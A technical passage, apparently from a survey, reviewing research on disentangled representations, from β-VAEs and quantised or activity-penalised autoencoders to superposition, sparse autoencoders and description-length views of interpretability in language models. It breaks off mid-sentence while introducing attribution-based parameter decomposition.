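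The right weight for the cost term, β, depends on the data. Huang, Hu and Yang (2021), in *Learning disentangled representation for classical models*, trained β-VAEs with two code units on 100,000 simulated states of the Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins that each point up or down. Neighbouring spins may line up, alternate or be disordered. Of the β values 1, 10, 100 and 2,000, only 100 gave one unit for alignment and another for alternation. At 2,000, the codes for all the states overlapped. It was easy to see which β had worked because physicists already knew that these two quantities distinguish the phases, but it would not be easy with unfamiliar data.

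### Three parts of the cost

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the KL term, averaged over all the pictures, into three parts:

average KL = I(z; n) + TC(z) + Σ_j KL(q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j)).

The first part is the mutual information between the code and the picture's index n, so it measures how much the code reveals about which picture it came from. The second is the total correlation of the units. The third measures how far each unit's overall distribution is from the prior.

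If one unit stores the disc's position, and its values are normally distributed across the pictures, all 3.32 bits are mutual information. Suppose a second unit stores the same position with its own noise. The cost doubles to 6.6 bits. About 3.8 of these are mutual information, because two noisy readings give the position slightly more precisely than one, and the other 2.8 are total correlation. So even an ordinary VAE has a penalty on duplication. The variants differ in which parts they penalise more heavily:

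| Method | What the extra penalty acts on |
|---|---|
| β-VAE | All three parts equally |
| AnnealedVAE (the capacity schedule) | The distance of the total from a target |
| FactorVAE and β-TCVAE | Total correlation |
| DIP-VAE | Total correlation and mismatch with the prior, by way of the units' covariances |

FactorVAE and β-TCVAE (Chen, Li and colleagues) have equivalent objectives, but FactorVAE estimates the total correlation with an additional network, while β-TCVAE estimates it from small batches of images.

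Achille and Soatto (2016), in *Information Dropout*, had already proved a related result for networks trained on any task. Fitting the prior to each unit separately removes the third part of the cost term, leaving mutual information plus total correlation. Their method multiplies each activation by noise whose strength depends on the input, and penalises the network for using little noise. A VAE is the special case where the task is to reconstruct the input. When they trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, raising β lowered both the total correlation and the test error, until β was so high that too little information got through. They treat low total correlation as disentanglement, but in this experiment they had no true factors to compare with the units.

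Chen, Li and colleagues tested models on dSprites and a set of synthetic faces, for which the true factors are known. They scored each model by the mutual information gap, which is large if one unit holds much more information about a factor than any other unit does. β-TCVAE scored higher than β-VAE, and lower total correlation was associated with higher scores. Dropping the penalty on mutual information made no significant difference.

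The penalty applies to the noisy values z, but researchers usually use the means μ as the representation after training. Locatello and colleagues found that stronger penalties generally lowered the total correlation of the noisy values but raised that of the means. The exception was one version of DIP-VAE, whose penalty applies to the means directly. Units that carry almost no information could cause this. Suppose one unit is precise, and a second has a mean that is always one tenth of the first's and a σ near 1. Their means are perfectly correlated, but their noisy values share less than 0.01 bits of information.

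### How the noise chooses the axes

None of these penalties explains why one unit should hold position and another size. The usual prior is rotationally symmetric, so for every β, rotating a code together with its noise leaves the KL term unchanged, and the decoder can undo the rotation as before. Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, conclude that β mainly controls how much the noisy codes of different pictures overlap. They got better disentanglement by choosing a prior without this symmetry, with little or no loss in reconstruction quality.

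Yet the units of VAEs with a rotationally symmetric prior often line up with the factors. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, attribute this to the encoder's noise. A standard encoder gives each unit its own σ and makes the noise in different units independent, so the noise can't rotate with the code. They assume that researchers adopted this restriction mainly for convenience, which explains the "by Accident" in the title.

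In their example, a linear decoder turns two units x and y into three outputs: 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. Noise in the units adds an average squared error of

(4² + 3² + 5²)σ_x² + (1² + 1² + 1²)σ_y² = 50σ_x² + 3σ_y².

For a fixed number of bits, the product σ_xσ_y is fixed as long as both are small. Storing x precisely and y roughly gives the smallest error, 2√(50 × 3) ≈ 24.5 times that product. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees and the decoder undoes the rotation, the two coefficients become 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest possible error rises to 52.4 times the product. Reducing the error to its original level would take about 1.1 more bits per picture.

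In general, the smallest error depends on the product of the lengths of the decoder's columns, where each column lists the effects of one unit on the outputs. A rotation can't change the area (or volume) that the columns span. The product of their lengths is at least that area, and equals it only if the columns are at right angles. The noise therefore pushes the decoder towards orthogonal columns, the condition Simon and colleagues used in their identifiability proofs. PCA also picks orthogonal directions.

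For nonlinear decoders, Rolínek and colleagues proved this locally, for small changes around each picture. The proof considers only the error from noise, and assumes that every unit is either precise or nearly pure noise. In their experiments, the networks were close to that state for more than 90% of the training time. They also trained a β-VAE whose encoder could produce correlated noise, which removes the proposed cause:

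| Model | Disentanglement, dSprites | Distance from orthogonality, dSprites | Disentanglement, linear test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| VAE | 0.21 | 1.08 | not reported |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.09 | 1.62 | 0.71 |
| β-VAE with correlated noise | 0.12 | 1.73 | 0.71 |

With correlated noise, the β-VAE did about as badly as an ordinary autoencoder. Two later works support this. In *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024), raising β improved disentanglement on dSprites only when the noise was independent. In 2026, Simon and colleagues replaced the independent noise in a β-VAE with a more flexible distribution to remove the pressure towards orthogonality. They concluded that disentanglement depends on independence and orthogonality, not on the VAE objective as such.

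This result supports fairly well the idea that short descriptions separate the factors, but it depends on a particular way of writing the descriptions. The mixed code takes more bits only because the encoder must add noise to each unit independently. If the encoder can use correlated noise, the mixed code is just as short.

The preference also disappears if the columns are orthogonal and equally long, as in the earlier test with two numbers. Position and size had the same variance there, so a VAE's noise would not favour keeping them apart. Burgess and colleagues trained a β-VAE on pictures of a single blob that could appear anywhere, and it represented the horizontal and vertical position in two units (an ordinary VAE used four). Since the two directions affect the pixels about equally, something else must have determined those axes, perhaps the square shape of the canvas. If two true factors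 change the same pixels in similar ways, their columns are not orthogonal, and the noise favours a mixture of them.

### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues tested on a large scale whether these methods work reliably. They covered the four kinds of VAE in the earlier table, which made six methods because they counted FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE separately. They trained each method with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on seven datasets, for a total of more than 12,000 models. A seed determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. All the models had the same architecture and ten code units.

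No method was consistently best. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, on average, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, so a run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than a run with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

Locatello and colleagues then tried to pick out the most disentangled runs without labels, using the reconstruction error, the KL term, the total correlation and the full loss. They found no clear relationship between any of these and the disentanglement scores. This is evidence against the least-complexity proposal in its simplest form. The full loss is the length of the message, so if the shortest descriptions were the disentangled ones, runs with a lower loss should have scored higher. The test is incomplete, though, because the loss leaves out the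 complexity of the decoder.

Labels from other datasets were only slightly more useful. On the same dataset and metric, but with a new seed, the setting that scored best in one run did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the metric was also different.

### Ten values per unit

*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) limits the code more directly, by allowing each unit only ten values, which the network learns. A unit can therefore hold at most 3.32 bits, the same as the noisy unit in the first example. The encoder computes a number for each unit and rounds it to the nearest allowed value. The method also uses unusually strong weight decay.

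A grid of allowed values has preferred axes, unlike a round prior. Two units with ten values each can store a 10 by 10 grid of positions and sizes. After a 45-degree rotation, the same 100 points would need 19 values per unit. The network could still assign the 100 combinations in a scrambled order, which weight decay is meant to discourage. Hsu and colleagues conjecture that the simplest map from an organised code to the data will be close to the true one. This is very similar to Dong and Zhou's proposal, but the penalty is easy to compute.

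The test used four image datasets with known factors, three of them chosen for their difficulty. Modularity is high if each unit has information about only one factor, and compactness is high if the information about each factor is in only one unit. D is Eastwood and Williams's score, computed here with a nonlinear probe.

| Method | Modularity | Linear readout | Compactness | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
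| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Quantised autoencoder | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Quantised, without weight decay | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

Quantisation helped even without strong weight decay, but combining the two worked much better. This is some of the best evidence that simple codes and simple maps together favour separate factors. Compactness was lower than for the VAEs, partly because every network had twice as many units as there were factors, and the quantised network used several units for factors with more than ten values.

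Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks may overstate how well the method works, because the true factors in them also take a limited number of values and the pictures have almost no noise. They also say that they don't understand why it works as well as it does. They tuned the penalty separately for each method and dataset, which is hard to do without knowing the true factors. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) extends quantisation to correlated factors. It also describes a 2024 method that combines quantisation with a preference for units that are independent and interact as little as possible in the decoder.

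Recent comparisons suggest that the choice of method matters more than it did in 2019. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports scores over ten seeds. On MPI3D, a set of pictures of a robot arm, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE both had a DCI score of 0.24, and the paper's own method had 0.46. That gap is much larger than the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of about 0.05 for each method. But on Cars3D, the ranking depended on the metric. The new method scored higher than FactorVAE on DCI (0.37 to 0.16) and lower on another metric (0.88 to 0.91).

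Choosing a good run has proved harder. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) found that diffusion autoencoders, which reconstruct a picture by gradually removing noise, can reconstruct equally well but differ in disentanglement. Controlling which noise levels were used during training made the results depend less on the seed in many settings, though new settings may need new tuning. The method in *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2026) uses the same settings for every dataset because tuning made little difference, whereas competing methods needed tuning against the true factors. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) trained VAEs and β-VAEs with ten seeds each, got markedly different codes, and reported the seed with the lowest reconstruction error. This rule needs no labels, but Locatello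 and colleagues had found reconstruction error to be an unreliable guide.

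## Can a cost on neural activity give each factor its own neuron?

A biological neuron uses energy when it fires, and its firing rate can't fall below zero. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) argued that these two constraints push a network towards neurons that each respond to a single factor. The paper's penalty is easy to compute because it is the squared activity of the neurons plus ordinary weight decay. It can also separate factors that change the image equally strongly, which the noise in a VAE cannot do.

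### The price of an offset

Let z be the list of neural activities and W the network's weights. Training minimises

Loss = task error + β₁ · average ‖z‖² + β₂ ‖W‖² + a penalty on negative activity.

The task may be to predict labels or reconstruct the input. ReLU units can replace the last term because they never output a negative number.

Suppose a disc's position e₁ and size e₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If each has its own neuron, the total average squared activity is 1/3 + 1/3 = 0.667. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, the neuron for (e₁ − e₂)/√2 can fall to −0.707, so it needs an offset of 0.707 to stay non-negative. The neuron for (e₁ + e₂)/√2 needs no offset, but both neurons then have a mean of 0.707 and a variance of 1/12. Each has an average squared activity of 0.5 + 0.083, for a total of 1.167.

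| Cost | One neuron per factor | 45-degree mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Squared activity, non-negative | 0.667 | 1.167 |
| Squared activity, negative values allowed, no offsets | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Squared activity, negative values allowed, best offsets | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Absolute activity, negative values allowed, best offsets | 0.500 | 0.471 |

Without the lower limit, rotation doesn't change the energy penalty, because it doesn't change the length of a vector. With the limit, the penalty after a rotation by an angle α is 1/6 + (1 + |sin 2α|)/2, which is lowest at 0 and 90 degrees. The rotation again doesn't change the weight decay penalty.

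The last row of the table shows that, for these factors, a penalty on absolute activity slightly favours the mixtures if activity can be negative, even though such penalties are a standard way to make codes sparse. Whittington and colleagues simulated a range of sparsity penalties and found that they didn't disentangle the factors.

The activity cost also does better than Fisher length or absolute weights on the two-sensor problem. If the sensors report the 45-degree mixtures, copying them has an activity cost of 1.167, while rotating them back to position and size has an activity cost of 0.667, with the same squared weights either way. The code with the lowest activity cost therefore separates position and size whether the sensors report those factors or their mixtures. This depends on the factors being uniformly distributed, so that their values fill a square. Normally distributed factors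 have no lowest value, so no finite offset would keep the neurons' activity non-negative.

The general proof follows the same reasoning. Let each neuron be a weighted sum of the factors plus an offset, z_j = Σ_k M_jk e_k + b_j, where the factors are independent, have mean 0 and variance σ², and range from −a to a. Independent factors can all take their worst values at once, so the offset has to be at least a Σ_k |M_jk|. With the smallest possible offsets, the average energy is

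(σ² + a²) Σ M_jk² + a² Σ_j Σ_{k≠l} |M_jk| |M_jl|.

If the total variance of the neurons is fixed, the first term is constant. The second is zero only if no neuron has weights on more than one factor. Even then, several neurons may encode the same factor, and some factors may be missing. A further theorem ensures that every factor appears by requiring the network to reconstruct data in which the factors' effects are equally strong and at right angles to one another.

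That theorem also holds the sum of the squared readout weights fixed. Otherwise the network could make every activity ten times smaller and every readout weight ten times larger, which would cut the energy by a factor of 100 without changing the output.

### Pairs of neurons

The published version of the reconstruction theorem covered any non-negative code and was false in that form. Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted the error, and in October 2026 Whittington and colleagues corrected the theorem and gave a counterexample.

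Two neurons can represent one quantity without an offset if one is active when the quantity is positive and the other when it is negative. Suppose two factors, such as position and size, are uniform between −1 and 1, and four neurons represent their 45-degree mixtures, with one such pair for each mixture. The energy is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with the same readout norm, and no non-negative code with that norm has a lower energy than 2/3. But a pair for position and a pair for size would also have an energy of 2/3, so with such pairs, rotation again leaves the activity cost unchanged.

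Real neurons form such pairs. The retina's ON and OFF cells respond to opposite changes in the same variable. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) found in *Convex Efficient Coding* that this split saves energy for variables that are often far from zero, but not for sparse ones, which are usually at or near zero. This matches the difference between the retina's dense codes and the cortex's sparse codes.

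The corrected theorem assumes that the activities are a linear function of the factors, so the evidence for nonlinear codes comes from experiments. Whittington and colleagues trained networks on six independent factors, each uniform between 0 and 1. In the supervised tasks, the input was a random rotation of the factors and the target was six random weighted sums of them. A harder version cubed the inputs and used five hidden layers. In the unsupervised tasks, autoencoders with ten code units reconstructed lists of 50 numbers, which were computed from the factors using a random matrix or a small random network.

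When the task was linear, the factors separated completely. In the nonlinear tasks, neurons in the early layers encoded mixtures of factors, which gradually separated in layers closer to the output of the supervised networks or the code of the autoencoders. Whittington and colleagues also added non-negativity and weight decay to a VAE and trained it on Shapes3D, a set of images of simple 3D scenes. Its disentanglement scores were competitive with those of specialised methods. They left out the activity penalty because the VAE's loss already includes the squared means.

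### Corners matter more than correlations

Independence guarantees that all the factors can reach their lowest values together, but correlated factors can do that too. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked out exactly which datasets make a linear, non-negative autoencoder separate the factors. They call a code modular if each neuron depends on at most one factor.

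The code with the smallest penalty is modular whenever every pair of factors occurs in all four combinations of their extreme values. It doesn't matter how often each combination occurs, as long as the network has to reconstruct all of them perfectly.

In the earlier example, 90% of the discs have the usual colour for their size, and all four combinations of size and hue occur. If size and hue are each equally often 0 and 1, the activity cost is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 with a separate neuron for each, and 1.5 with the 45-degree mixtures. Minimising the sum of the unit entropies selected a unit for "usual colour" instead of one for hue. That substitution isn't possible here, because the network has to read out hue as a weighted sum, and no weighted sum of size and "usual colour" gives the hue.

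The exact condition allows some corners to be missing. Shift each factor so that its mean is 0, and flip it if necessary so that its lowest value is no further from 0 than its highest. The best code is modular if, for every set of weights w that mixes two or more factors,

(min w·s)² + Σ_{j≠k} w_j w_k cov(s_j, s_k) > Σ_j (w_j min s_j)²,

where s is the list of factor values and each minimum is over the dataset. The two sides compare the energy of a mixed neuron with that of separate neurons for the same factors, after cancelling the variances that both have in common. The strength of the weight penalty doesn't appear in the condition.

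For example, let position (s₁) and size (s₂) each range from −1 to 1, and cut the same triangle off every corner of the square so that |s₁| + |s₂| never exceeds 1.2. The factors are still uncorrelated. A neuron for s₁ + s₂ now needs an offset of only 1.2, whose square is 1.44, while separate neurons need offsets of 1 each, whose squares add up to 2. Mixing therefore gives a lower activity penalty. The threshold for this shape is √2, so if the limit were 1.5, the mixed neuron's squared offset would be 2.25 and separate neurons would give the lower penalty.

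Dorrell and colleagues found datasets in which removing a single point turned the best code from modular to mixed, as the inequality predicts. Across many generated datasets, the inequality predicted which codes would be modular, but the statistical dependence between the factors did not.

They then tried to separate range from dependence in nonlinear networks. In one task, the network saw an image with a single bright pixel and had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. Removing corner combinations from the training data made the neurons increasingly mixed. Removing the combinations along the diagonal did not, although this changes the data more drastically. Correlating the two answers while keeping every combination possible caused less mixing than removing corner combinations, even when the answers shared the same amount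 of information in both cases.

The same pattern appeared in a nonlinear autoencoder and in the quantised autoencoder of Hsu and colleagues, trained on realistic pictures from the Isaac3D dataset. The quantised autoencoder has no penalty on activity, but its ten allowed values per unit and strong weight decay apparently have a similar effect. This suggests that the importance of corners isn't specific to energy costs.

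Dorrell and colleagues also tested the theory on linear recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each time step. They trained the networks to produce two cosine waves. Individual neurons mixed the waves when one frequency was a multiple of the other, but separate neurons carried them when the ratio of the frequencies was irrational. This fits the theory, because cos t and cos 2t, for example, are never both −1, so that corner of their joint range is missing. With an irrational ratio, the waves eventually come arbitrarily close to every corner.

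The theory may also explain why two experiments on grid cells in the rodent entorhinal cortex gave different results. Grid cells fire at regularly spaced locations. In one experiment the grid pattern warped towards rewarded places, and in the other it rotated but still represented only space. Location and reward were dependent in both experiments, so dependence alone, to which Whittington and colleagues attributed warping, can't explain the difference. Dorrell and colleagues point out that some combinations of location and reward were impossible in the experiment with warping, while every combination was possible in the other. In their simulations, neurons for position and reward stayed separate until the rewards had fixed locations in every room.

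Perfect reconstruction is an important assumption here. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network on the four corners of a square, one of which had a probability of 0.01. The code was modular when reconstruction errors were penalized heavily, but with a lighter penalty the network no longer reconstructed the rare corner accurately and mixed the factors. How often a combination occurs therefore does matter in ordinary training, which always leaves some error.

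A neuron that represents a single factor can also look mixed to a researcher who doesn't know all the factors. In another simulation, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron represented only one of them. When the analysis included only two of the objects, some neurons appeared to represent both, but they actually represented the third.

These theorems about range assume that the network receives the factors themselves. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington extended the exact condition to any linear mixture of the factors. If two factors affect the data similarly, weight decay encourages the network to encode them similarly. This can mix factors that would otherwise separate, or separate factors that would otherwise mix, so the corner condition alone no longer determines whether factors separate.

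### Enough neurons, or too few

Whittington and colleagues had to assume a linear code. Zhou and Klindt instead derive linearity from the task. In their setting, a nonlinear process turns the factors z into an input, and a network learns to classify it. The true probabilities of the classes depend on weighted sums of the factors:

p(class | z) = softmax(W*z),

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Let n′ be the number of independent directions in factor space that affect these probabilities (the rank of W*, after subtracting the average row), and let m be the number of neurons in the final hidden layer.

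If m is at least n′, every network with the lowest possible loss has activities of the form Az plus a part that the readout ignores. This is because the logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities is linear in z, and a network that gets all the probabilities right has to reproduce these log-ratios with weighted sums of its activities. The encoder must therefore undo the nonlinear process, at least for the directions of z that affect the class probabilities. Vafidis and colleagues proved a similar result for networks that answer yes-or-no questions. Both results allow the activities to be any linear mixture of the factors.

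Their theorem that each neuron must carry one factor has much stricter conditions. Activities must be non-negative, there must be exactly as many neurons as factors, and every factor must affect the classes. Within each class, the factors must be independent and exponentially distributed, and the average variance of the activities within classes must be fixed. Training must then find the network with the least energy among those with the lowest loss. Because A can't contain negative weights, any neuron that mixes two factors adds a positive cross term to the energy, as in the proof by Whittington and colleagues. The pairs in the counterexample can't occur either, because having exactly as many neurons as factors leaves none over for activity that the readout ignores.

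Zhou and Klindt tested this with five factors and 100 classes. All the networks recovered the factors almost perfectly up to a linear mixture. Without weight decay, only the networks with both sparse factors and ReLU outputs moved towards one factor per neuron, and only slowly. The next table shows ten runs at each strength of weight decay. The score is the average correlation between factors and neurons after matching them one to one.

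| Weight decay | Runs that reached 0.90 | Median final score | Median updates to reach 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 10 | 0.878 | 640,000 |
| 0.003 | 7 of 10 | 0.946 | 569,000 |
| 0.01 | 9 of 10 | 0.993 | 297,000 |
| 0.03 | 10 of 10 | 0.987 | 133,500 |

(The last column covers only the runs that got there within a million updates.)

They then broke the assumptions one at a time, with weight decay at 0.03. Moderate dependence between the factors had little effect, and the score was 0.968. Negative factor values had a much larger effect. Flipping the sign of a tenth of the values lowered the score to 0.770, and flipping half lowered it to 0.049.

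Allowing negative activities, however, hardly changed the result. Networks with linear outputs still scored 0.968, although the proof depends on non-negative neurons. Weight decay can't fully explain this, because rotating a linear output layer doesn't change the weight penalty. The optimiser may have helped, since it adapts the step size for each weight separately, which makes its updates depend on the rotation. The experiment is stronger evidence for the prediction that neurons will align with the factors than for the proposed reason.

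With fewer than n′ neurons, the best encoder is nonlinear except by special coincidence. A linear encoder would have to ignore at least one direction that affects the classes, so its predictions would stay the same along that direction while the true probabilities changed. Zhou and Klindt show that if such an encoder were optimal, its readout would have to give every class the same probability for every input, and a slightly different linear encoder would do better.

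They checked this with eight relevant directions and between two and ten neurons. With fewer than eight neurons, a nonlinear encoder always had a lower loss than a linear one. With eight or more, both were almost perfect. The experiment didn't measure how well the factors could be recovered. But if the factors can vary freely in eight dimensions, fewer than eight neurons must lose some information, because no continuous code with fewer than eight dimensions can give every combination of factors its own value.

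Sparse factors are an exception, because only a few are active at a time and they don't fill the whole space. Another test used 16 factors, classes that depended on eight weighted sums of them, and a network with eight neurons. An ordinary linear decoder recovered only about half the variance of the factors, but a decoder that looked for the sparsest explanation recovered almost all of it when one, two or three factors were active. This arrangement is called superposition in language models. The network still had n′ neurons, which was enough to hold the information that the classes required.

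Zhou and Klindt also looked for signs of aligned neurons in real systems, where nobody knows the true factors. They reasoned that if two networks each give a factor its own neuron, those two neurons should resemble each other. They therefore scored each neuron's interpretability automatically and compared the score to the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another system.

The two measures were positively correlated in all 12 comparisons between four vision models, and more weakly between three small language models (GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama). For two macaques that saw the same 3,200 images, the correlations were 0.158 (p = 0.099) and 0.135 (p = 0.31), neither statistically significant. Even the clearer results for the models are weak evidence about activity costs, because none of these comparisons varied a cost or the number of neurons, and a neuron with erratic responses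 would probably score badly on both measures.

### Is energy a kind of complexity?

Squared activity measures how large the values in a code are, not how much information they hold. The readout weights can compensate for any change of scale, so activity is informative about complexity only when the weights are limited or the amount of noise is fixed. It resembles in this respect the energy-based metrics that Dong and Zhou considered before choosing the Fisher metric.

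The example with uniform position and size shows that two codes can differ substantially in energy while carrying almost the same amount of information. The separate and mixed codes determine each other exactly, and with small, equal noise in each neuron, storing the neurons' activities jointly takes practically the same number of bits in either code. The neurons' variances also add up to the same total in both codes. The entire difference in energy, between 0.667 and 1.167, comes from the neurons' average activity, which is the same for every picture and so needs describing only once.

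A VAE converts energy into bits because its loss includes ½μ² nats for each unit. With the usual prior, centred on zero, the non-negative mixed code would need an extra 0.25 nats (0.36 bits) per picture. Centring the prior on each unit's own average would remove that difference.

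## Does minimising description length find interpretable parts in language models?

Penalising neural activity can give each factor its own neuron only if there are enough neurons. Language models seem to have far more features to store than neurons, and most features are absent from most inputs. The best code for a network of limited width then makes features share neurons, which is a problem for Dong and Zhou's claim that the least complex representation is disentangled. In response, researchers have looked for a short description of this shared code, or of the weights that produce it, and checked whether people can understand the description's parts.

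### Two features in one neuron

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a small network that shows when overlap pays. Its input x is a list of n features, each of which is usually zero and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, h = Wx, where m is smaller than n, and then reconstructs it as

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Training minimises Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

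A network that has one neuron for two equally important features can use the neuron for the first feature and always output the average value for the second. Or it can use the weights W = [1, −1], so that a positive neuron value stands for the first feature and a negative value for the second. These weights work perfectly unless both features are active at once. If the features are 0.8 and 0.3, the neuron holds 0.5 and the network outputs 0.5 and 0.

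Let p be the probability that a feature is active. With the best constant guess in the first case and no bias in the second, the average losses are:

| p | Keep one feature: p/3 − p²/4 | Overlap both: p²/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Overlapping is better when p is below 4/7. The ReLU makes this possible by setting the unwanted negative signal to zero. A linear network never gains by storing more features than it has neurons, and it does best by keeping the most important ones.

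Elhage and colleagues studied a network that had to store five features in two neurons. When all the features were always active, it stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature makes its neighbours look about 31% active, and a negative bias has to remove this false signal.

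Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied the same model with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. Narrow networks did not store some features at all, even though all were equally common. Wider networks stored more, and at a critical width they stored every feature. That width is roughly proportional to E ln(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active. Here E ln(n/E) is about 265, so the network needs far fewer neurons than features. The loss depends only weakly on the width m below the critical width, and falls in proportion to 1/m above it. If some features are more common than others, the network stores the common ones first.

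So when neurons are scarce, the most efficient code is entangled, and better training would not disentangle it. But the number of neurons is a poor measure of how many bits a code needs. Barlow and colleagues had found that a code with more units can have less total entropy, because units that are nearly always off take very few bits to describe. Interpretability researchers use the same idea to undo superposition.

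### Counting features and counting bits

A sparse autoencoder translates a layer's activations x into a much longer list f, most of whose entries are zero:

f = φ(Wₑx + bₑ),

where φ is an activation function such as ReLU. Each entry of f, called a latent, has its own direction in activation space. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents to reconstruct x. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus λ times a measure of how many latents are active. Researchers have extracted millions of directions from language models this way. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one feature, so the longer list is a disentangled version of the original code.

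The average number of active latents, L₀, is an unreliable guide to whether a sparse autoencoder has found interpretable parts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a latent for punctuation marks may split into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. In a related problem, absorption, a general latent fails to activate on inputs that activate a more specific one. For example, a latent for animals might activate for every animal except birds, because a separate latent represents birds. Absorption lowers L₀, since a bird activates one latent instead of two.

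L₀ also ignores the cost of stating which latents are active. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a way to send activations in a two-part message, which consists of the latents for every input and the decoder. With enough data, the latents account for nearly all of its length. If the dictionary has D latents and each active value takes B bits, the latents for one input need at most about

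L₀(B + log₂ D) bits.

The second term is the number of bits needed to identify a latent. For one layer of GPT-2, a published sparse autoencoder has 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on average. At 7 bits per value, describing the active latents takes 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits per token (a word or piece of a word). Sending the layer's 768 activations directly, at the same precision, takes 5,376 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair because the sparse autoencoder loses information (it explains 93% of the variance).

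At the opposite extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. L₀ would then be 1, the lowest possible value for a code that always has at least one active latent, but identifying that latent would take 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give a total of 13,993 bits, apparently because they multiplied by the 7 bits of precision instead of adding them. The formula gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than 1,405. The formula also leaves out the decoder, which can't be negligible here because the dictionary would have about 10⁶⁰² entries.

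Minimising description length can also discourage splitting. Suppose features A and B are each present 10% of the time, independently. A dictionary with one latent for each has an L₀ of 0.20. Adding a third latent for when both appear, and using the original two only when one feature appears alone, reduces L₀ to 0.19. But the sum of the latents' entropies rises from 0.938 to 0.954 bits, so the two original latents give the shorter description.

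This depends on the features being nearly independent. If A and B usually occur together, so that both are present 8% of the time, the three latents take only 0.685 bits, and splitting gives the shorter description even if A and B are the true factors. The same problem arose with the size and hue of a disc when most discs had the usual colour for their size.

Absorption is harder to prevent. Suppose 20% of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. There are several ways to encode this:

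| Code | L₀ | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "bird", coded separately | 0.3 | 1.191 |
| "Other animal" and "bird", coded separately | 0.2 | 0.938 |
| "Animal", then "bird" only if there is an animal | 0.3 | 0.922 |

When the features are coded separately, description length favours absorption, just as L₀ does. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that a hierarchical code, in which "bird" can appear only after "animal", always takes fewer bits than the absorbed one, though it saves only 0.016 bits in this example. Description length favours the natural concepts here only if the coding scheme already allows for a hierarchy.

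Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their criterion on MNIST's handwritten digits. They trained sparse autoencoders with different dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, and compared those with the same reconstruction error on test images. They rounded the values to about 5 bits, which barely changed the error, then summed the entropies of the latents and chose the dictionary with the smallest total. Its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The latents looked like small fragments of digits in smaller dictionaries, which had more active latents, and like whole digits from the dataset in larger ones.

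The result is encouraging, but Ayonrinde and colleagues judged the latents by eye, and nobody knows the true factors of handwriting. The method uses description length only to choose among finished models, so it requires training many of them. Ayonrinde and colleagues left adding the entropy to the training loss for future work.

More recent methods try to prevent these problems during training. *Tree SAE* (2026) learns a hierarchy of latents. *C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to sparsity penalties that are applied to each input separately, which lets the autoencoder represent the same feature with different latents on different inputs. It adds a penalty that encourages consistent choices of latents across a batch of inputs. Neither this penalty nor the sparsity penalty is a count of bits. *C²R* reports less splitting and absorption without worse reconstruction.

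### Describing the weights instead

A short description of the activations doesn't explain how the network computes them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, apply description length to the weights. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), writes all the network's weights as a sum of components, each of which can spread over many neurons and layers. It has three aims:

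- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: the network needs as few components as possible for any one input.
- Simplicity: each component has as low a rank as possible.

A matrix of rank one reads a single direction in its input and writes to a single direction in its output. A matrix of rank r is a sum of r such pieces. If there are C components, and α is the number of bits needed to state how strongly one piece acts, the description for an input takes

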